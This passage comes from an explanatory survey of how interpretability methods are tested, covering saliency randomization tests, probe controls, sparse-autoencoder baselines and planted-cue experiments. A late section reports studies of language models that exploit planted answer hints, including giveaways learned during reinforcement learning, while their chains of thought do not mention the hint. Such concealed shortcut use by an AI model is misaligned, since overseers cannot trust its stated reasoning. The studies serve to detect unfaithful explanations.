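Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods with the efficient version, reversing the 2018 result. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so Hedström and colleagues say that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. But all of them scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently best. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image) and one version of LRP ranked slightly below random maps.

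Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable scores after tiny changes to the images or weights and different scores after large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. In all 16 settings, one of the new versions scored highest, but the gains were small and often less than the variation between runs.

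They also compared the two orders of randomization. Randomizing a single layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance in both. But the maps changed faster when they randomized the bottom layers first, even for Guided Backpropagation, which had looked almost unaffected when they started at the top. Both orders end with the same fully random network, so the difference comes from the steps in between. The simplest remedy is to skip those steps and compare the trained network with a fully random one.

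### Newer results

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects published results on which methods pass the randomization tests. It lists the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as passing both tests and Guided Backpropagation as failing both, based mostly on the 2018 study. Grad-CAM's result depends on the variant. It lists no results for LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods. It also warns that results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset.

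Experiments from 2026 support the warning. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image network and compared the maps before and after. Lower numbers mean that the map changed more:

| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

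Deconvolution, the method on which Guided Backpropagation builds, clearly failed this partial test because its maps kept almost exactly the same ranking of pixels. Yet judged by SSIM alone, Deconvolution would seem to depend on the weights more than Integrated Gradients does.

Other measures can make a map appear to fail the randomization test even though it has changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After full randomization, the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although each is high exactly where the other is low.

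SmoothGrad's pass is now in some doubt. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested it on 40 apple images with a network that detects crop disease:

| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the randomization test because low-level image structure determines much of its map. SmoothGrad's hottest point fell on the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's did, which would otherwise seem to be in its favour. The verdict may be a little harsh, though, because the gap between the methods is large when only the top layers are random, which is where Binder and colleagues' objection applies, but small when the whole network is random.

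A newer method can avoid this dispute by passing the test whatever order the layers are shuffled in. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested maps that show why a network treats two inputs as similar or different. It shuffled the network's weights from the top layer down, from the bottom layer up and one layer at a time. The maps lost their structure after the first layer was shuffled, whether the shuffling began at the top or the bottom.

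### How much a pass or a failure counts

Failing a randomization test is strong evidence against a saliency method if the test meets three conditions. First, the whole network should be randomized. Second, there should be reason to expect the trained and random networks to rely on different features. Third, the similarity measure should distinguish positive from negative values if the user will see the difference. If the maps still match, they can't be showing what training changed. Guided Backpropagation's failure on bone X-rays meets the first condition and probably the second. But the method passed on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, so it may not fail for every network and image.

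Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method could outline the lungs whenever the network is confident that a patient has pneumonia, and draw random dots otherwise. A random network is rarely confident, so the map would usually change completely and the method would pass. But the method would still outline the lungs for a network that relied on the metal token. Real methods can have the same problem. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, even though its averaging step can highlight places the network didn't use.

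*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the comparison with a random network as a hypothesis test, and notes that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations for random networks. It calls correcting such errors "a low bar" and suggests more demanding comparisons, such as randomizing a single block or using a partly trained network. Each addresses a narrower question. For instance, comparing against a partly trained network can show whether a map reflects something learned late in training.

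Even these comparisons may be easier than the one a hospital needs, which is between a network that relies on the lung and one that relies on the token. A random network differs from a trained one in almost every way, so a fairly crude method can tell them apart. The lung and token networks may give the same answer on the same X-ray with equal confidence, and a method could pass every randomization test and still draw the same map for both.

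## Random baselines for features found inside language models

Randomized networks are also a useful check on methods for finding features inside language models. These methods lead to claims such as "this feature represents mentions of hospitals", which can convince a reader even if the model learned nothing about hospitals.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers first dealt with this problem in probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun, from a language model's activations for that word. If the probe succeeds, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property. But the probe might just recognize each word and memorize its usual label.

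Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much memorizing a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech in the real task. "Cat" might be an adverb, for instance, in every sentence where it appears. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them. They then defined

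selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Here are the results for two probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes do the real task equally well, but the one with a hidden layer also memorizes arbitrary labels very well, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

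Selectivity is a discriminant test with word identity as the rival construct, and it can change what we would conclude about a model from accuracy alone. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and only 20.6 for the random network. The accuracy scores alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang conclude from selectivity that probes on the random network relied more on recognizing words, while probes on the second layer had to use something ELMo had learned.

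*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which makes the control task easy in a way that labeling real language isn't. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the probe's help, and reports that this avoids the tuning that selective probes require.

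A control task only measures the shortcut it was designed to detect, so new uses of probes need new controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other.

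### How researchers score SAE features

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what its features mean. There may be tens of thousands of them, so researchers usually give the job to language models. This is called auto-interpretability:

1. Collect the passages on which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what activates the feature.
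3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to recognize where the feature is active.
4. Score its answers.

In "detection", the model picks out whole passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words activated the feature. In "simulation", the model predicts how active the feature is on each word, which takes much more compute.

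Researchers also use three other kinds of score:

- Reconstruction measures how closely the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. Explained variance, the usual score, is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.
- Sparse probing measures how well a probe that uses only one or a few features can detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French.
- Causal editing transfers feature values from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

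Auto-interpretability measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the model learned the feature or uses it. Suppose one feature is active only on the word "papers" and another is active on ironic remarks. A language model can describe the first in a few words and recognize it nearly every time, but it will make mistakes about irony. An SAE full of single-word features would therefore get a higher average score than one full of features like irony, though it would tell us much less about the model.

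### Features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before any training.
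- A model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained word vectors left in place.
- A noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each word every time it appears.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write and test the descriptions. Fuzzing scores for the noise control were near chance, and the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. The random versions of the smallest model did relatively badly, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the results for trained and random weights overlapped.

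Descriptions of features in random models can sound sophisticated. In one model with entirely random weights, the passages that most activated a feature all contained "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". According to its description, the feature represented people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the description might think the model had a concept of authority.

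Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens (words or pieces of words):

entropy = −sum over tokens t of p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. The base of the logarithm only sets the units. In base 2, a feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits.

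| Version | Auto-interpretability | Token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar to trained, especially in large models | Tends to be low, with no rise in later layers |
| Noise control | Near chance | High throughout |

Entropy can't replace auto-interpretability, because the noise control would score very well on entropy, but the two measures are more useful together. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. They responded to many different words, and a description still captured what those words had in common. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions.

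### What a random network preserves

One reply, which Heap and colleagues discuss themselves, is that the SAEs may be right about the random models. Suppose the input x to a layer combines a few items from a long list, so that x = Dz, where z records which items are present and D gives each item a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same. An SAE trained on the output could recover z, and its features would accurately describe what the random layer passes on. The noise control supports this reply, since a word has no consistent vector in that control and the scores fall to chance. Random networks may also create such structure. In toy experiments, the outputs of a small random network were fairly sparse even when its inputs were pure noise.

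A similar result for a random network may be correct, as in Yona and Greenfeld's objection to weight randomization for saliency maps. The feature for "papers" does exist in the random model. But a high score isn't evidence that a model learned the feature or computes something with it.

Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which auto-interpretability separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The chess result makes sense if the reply is correct. Whether a knight is attacking two pieces at once depends on where several pieces stand, so a network has to compute it. But many concepts in text have their own word, which even a random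 network can pass along.

### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers can also randomize the SAE and leave the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a simpler test on synthetic data whose true features they knew.

One study trained four popular sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. These directions were the true features, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 features of its own, with the right number active at a time. When all the true features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When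 some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

For the tests on real activations, it helps to know that an SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones to rebuild the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

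- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each feature are random, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds for activation.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

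The baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, no single baseline achieved all of this. These are the results for the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
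| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers, with three training runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though often by a small margin. Three runs may be too few to detect real differences in the other comparisons.

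The editing test also has a flaw. Its score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an SAE that never changed anything would get about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, so a close match between trained and random SAEs means little on this test.

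### Is the soft-frozen decoder really random?

A null model should either have nothing relevant to find or be unable to find it. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder comes close to meeting this standard. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature. They also observe that in ordinary training, most directions were still near their starting points when reconstruction had almost stopped improving.

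But training can align a direction with a feature far better than chance without bringing it that close. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point still has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Training can point this part in any perpendicular direction, so it can produce a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can reach about 29 times that similarity, so it isn't a null model. Raising the minimum similarity with the starting point to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even that limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature.

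A more basic problem is that the encoder trains freely in both decoder baselines. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is a much better null model for these two metrics, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, and its probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE.

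The baselines show that an SAE can score well even if its decoder directions are far from the true features, which matters because researchers use those directions to steer models. But the close scores in the main comparison don't show that a random SAE is as good as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict against SAEs.

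### An audit of SAE benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) included an SAE with entirely random weights in an audit of six metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Two of these metrics have not yet been described here. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men, and checks how much of the bias disappears after deleting the features most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one profession and checks whether this harms that profession's probe more than the others.

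Chanin compared a standard trained SAE with the random one, which had the same average number of active features, and with a copy of the trained SAE whose decoder directions were shuffled among the features:

| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
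| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The trained SAE beat the random one on all six metrics, though the gap on TPP was not much larger than the noise. Shuffling the decoder had no detectable effect on the two probing metrics or auto-interpretability, which confirms that these three metrics test only the encoder.

This doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues, because they randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. Their comparison tests whether a score depends on what the language model learned, while Chanin's tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Auto-interpretability scores can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but often not a trained language model from a random one.

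Separating trained from random SAEs is also not enough to make a metric valid. SCR separated them easily but did badly on Chanin's other tests. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAE trained. On synthetic data with known features, SCR's rank correlation with the true quality of the SAEs was 0.65 with 10 features deleted and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

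Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts the SAEs could be expected to represent. But it stopped distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE had over 99% accuracy on single-feature concepts, though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability or causal editing this way, because both need real language.

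The audit also measured reliability by repeating the auto-interpretability test on the same SAE. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.004 with 1,000 features and about 0.010 with 200. Korznikov and colleagues ran the test once, with 200 features, so their gap of 0.03 is only about twice the standard deviation we would expect for the difference between two runs.

Convergent validity was weak for variants of one SAE design, which are what developers usually need to compare. The metrics' rankings of these variants had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for very different SAEs.

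### Matching features to human concepts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with labels that people had given to images, which described birds ("striped belly", for example) or named the objects in everyday scenes. The SAEs came from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, so the results may not carry over to language models.

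The MATCHScore metric finds a feature, or a small group of features, that is active on images with a given label, and calculates F1 for the match. A second metric, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid or a striped belly. It tests whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears.

They compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using CLIP:

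| Metric | What it measures | Separated trained from untrained SAEs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATCHScore | Match with human labels | Yes |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one attribute | Yes, untrained scores were near zero |
| MS | Whether similar images activate a feature | Hardly |
| FMS | How well features predict labelled attributes | On everyday scenes, but not on birds |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | No, the untrained SAE scored higher |

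An untrained SAE gets some matches by chance, and gets more as the number of features grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract its score when they compare SAEs of different sizes. Even after this correction, a good match can be misleading. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, MATCHScore mostly rose with the number of features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the matched features apparently responded to something that tends to occur with the labelled attribute, rather than to the attribute itself.

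MATCHScore passes the test with untrained SAEs, but like other comparisons with human annotations, it measures plausibility. For example, an accurate feature for the water behind seabirds would add nothing to the score, because the bird labels don't mention the background. TAPAScore is better evidence because it is based on changing the image and measuring the feature's response. But it covers only attributes that people have labelled, and a feature can respond to a striped belly without affecting the model's output.

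### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. It tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

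The paper proposes that researchers treat explanations as estimates, in the way a poll result is an estimate. They should say which questions about the model an explanation is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They should then report the uncertainty and test the finding against stated alternatives. To test a score against random networks, for example, they can apply the same method to B randomized copies of the model and calculate

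p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies did as well as the real model, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real model.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 random copies for each. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, but did not significantly beat the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random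 ones.

BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech despite these results. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers, as in the reply to Heap and colleagues. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add. Comparing with guessing instead would credit the trained layers with information that was already in the input.

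Testing other explanations requires other comparisons, many of which take little compute. For example, researchers can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activations without retraining the language model. Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as acknowledged in the paper, but readers can see the choice.

As with saliency maps, a random network is too weak a baseline for testing whether an explanation is faithful or only matches expert beliefs. A medical model could learn a feature for signs of pneumonia and still base its diagnosis on the hospital's name. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare the medical model with a trained model that represents the same signs but doesn't use them.

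## Experiments in which the model's real reasons are known

Judging an explanation would be much easier if we already knew what the model relied on. Researchers can sometimes train or edit a model so that it has a particular reason for its answers, then check whether that reason appears in the explanation.

Psychologists call a test of this kind known-groups validation. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, patients with an anxiety disorder should score higher on it than people without one. Interpretability researchers can create such groups instead of having to find them, as psychologists do. For instance, they can train one network to rely on a hospital tag and another to ignore it.

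To test an explanation method, we need a model whose reason we know, so that we can check whether the explanation identifies that reason. To test a faithfulness metric, we need pairs of explanations in which we know one is more faithful, so that we can check whether the metric gives that one the better score.

### Bird photographs with random labels

It is surprisingly hard to make a network rely on one particular cue. If we stamp a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, the network could use the watermark, the tumour or both, and we wouldn't know what a faithful map should mark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dealt with this by making everything except the cue less useful:

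1. Take images from two classes. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content can now expect to be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time.
2. Add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on all the positive images.
3. Train a network. If its accuracy on new images is clearly above max(r, 1 − r), it must be using the cue.

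With r = 0.5, a coin toss decides every label, so an accuracy of 95% has to come from the cue. The score for a saliency map is then the share of its heat that falls where the cue can appear:

attribution share = heat inside the region / total heat

The region must include everywhere the cue could appear, even on images without it. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, the network may classify an image as negative because the corner is empty, and a faithful map should still mark the corner.

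Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with random labels, each on a pair of similar bird species and one of five cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noisy pixels. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image) on the roughly 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate. The attribution share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map with attribution spread evenly would have scored 40%.

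The results also depended on the cue. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when the network was relying on its absence. A network must have relied more on the cue as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's attribution to watermarks clearly rose as well. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

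Another experiment made the original labels partly informative again. Suppose the network is always right. The cue alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding the cue to the original content raises it from at most r to 1. Shapley values average these two gains and divide by the total gain of 0.5, so the cue's share should be at least

½ × [0.5 + (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

With r = 0.7, for example, the cue should get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP approximates Shapley values, but the watermark was the only cue for which its attribution clearly fell as r rose.

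### The word "the" in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have relied on these articles.

One network used attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. Some researchers treat these weights as explanations. The weights barely reflected the fact that only the articles mattered, since articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

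In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. When these useful articles came first, one network put almost all its attention on them, as we would hope. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers trained the same network ten more times. Over all 11 runs, the useful articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Someone who had trained only one network could easily have concluded that attention is faithful.

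Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better. In the simple version, they selected the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting, where the model tended to pick the first few words of the review. In the harder version, they still selected articles almost exclusively, but some were irrelevant, especially when the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning.

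The rationale models' success is good evidence of faithfulness because no reader would give "the" as a reason for liking a beer. A method that marked the words people expect, such as "crisp", would have failed.

### When users don't suspect the shortcut

A hospital usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the hand X-rays, for instance, every image of a child before puberty had the tag.

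To check that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They kept networks that switched more than 85% of the time, and compared them with normal networks that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. Then they measured how closely each saliency map resembled a map that marked only the cue, using structural similarity (SSIM). These are the results for images with the tag:

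| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The results for networks that rely on the tag are less encouraging when compared with those for the other networks. On the dog photographs, the gradient's maps looked slightly more like the tag-only map when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 randomization tests, had the highest detection scores here, but also the highest scores when there was nothing to detect. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

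A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps differed for most methods. They still conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. A hospital has only one network, so it couldn't make this comparison, and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the image.

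They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. One type of explanation, TCAV, tests how strongly a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes, affects the output. Another shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

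| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Network with a shortcut, no warning | Network with a shortcut, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty network. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well use a network with that rating. With a warning, only the participants who saw TCAV rejected the network, and TCAV can test for a shortcut only if someone has thought of it.

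*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing explanations of every type. However, an explanation can contain a detectable trace of a shortcut that a person doesn't notice, and the user study tested whether people notice.

### Hints in a language model's prompt

With language models, researchers can plant a cue by giving away the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses two kinds of hint. An explicit hint states the answer in the prompt. An implicit hint is a giveaway in the training data that the model can't detect at first but learns to exploit during reinforcement learning. The researchers check whether the model relied on a hint by removing it. If the answer was right with the hint and is wrong without it, they classify the reasoning as a shortcut, however sensible the chain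 of thought looks.

This check misses cases in which a model copies the answer from the hint but could also have solved the question without it, because its answer would still be right after the hint was removed.

Researchers then usually check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, which requires the kind of judgment that planting the hint was supposed to avoid. In 2026, Young tested three ways of detecting an acknowledgment on 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models, all from cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The three methods were a search for set phrases, the same search combined with a language model, and a language model acting as judge. Young argues that the rate of acknowledgment is not an objective property of a model, although researchers often report it as a single figure, such as 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their comparison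 of metrics for this reason.

Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out much of what happened in the model. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other metrics. The general point is fair, but the figure is only as reliable as those metrics, and most metrics for chains of thought have done poorly when researchers tested them on known cases.

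### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a disagreement over a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations for the model's verdict, sufficiency ranked the one from LIME last. Another metric, the share of words that must be deleted before the answer changes, ranked it first. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity:

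D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Here F is the metric, and u and v are two explanations of the same output. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that picks at random has 0.5.

To estimate it, they needed pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was more faithful. They assumed that an explanation from an established method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, is almost certainly more faithful than one that gives each word a random score. They also proved that if the probability that this assumption is wrong is less than ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

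They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models. These are the average diagnosticities:

| Metric | BERT | Small convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does confidence rise with importance as words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Share of words deleted before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
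| Correlation between a word's importance and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Does deleting the top word change the answer? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric looks worse than it is because Chan and colleagues count ties as failures. It gives each explanation only a yes or a no, depending on whether deleting one word changes the model's answer. Deleting one word rarely does, so both explanations usually get a no.

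Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and need at most five runs of the model per explanation, so Chan and colleagues recommend them. But explanations are easy to tell from random scores. Suppose a reader would mark four words in a 20-word review as the reasons for its verdict, and an explanation marks four words, including two of the reader's. Four random words would include fewer than two of the reader's about 84% of the time. A metric that only counted overlap with the reader's choices would therefore have a diagnosticity of about 84% on such reviews, higher than any metric in the study, without running the model.

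The comparison may also favour metrics that delete words. One of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word is deleted. Comprehensiveness uses nearly the same procedure, so some of the agreement between the two probably comes from their shared procedure (method variance).

### Two versions of a model with different reasons

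A harder test would use two explanations that are equally convincing but only one of which is true of the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a way to make such pairs by editing what a language model "knows". They call the result causal diagnosticity. It works like this:

1. Start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
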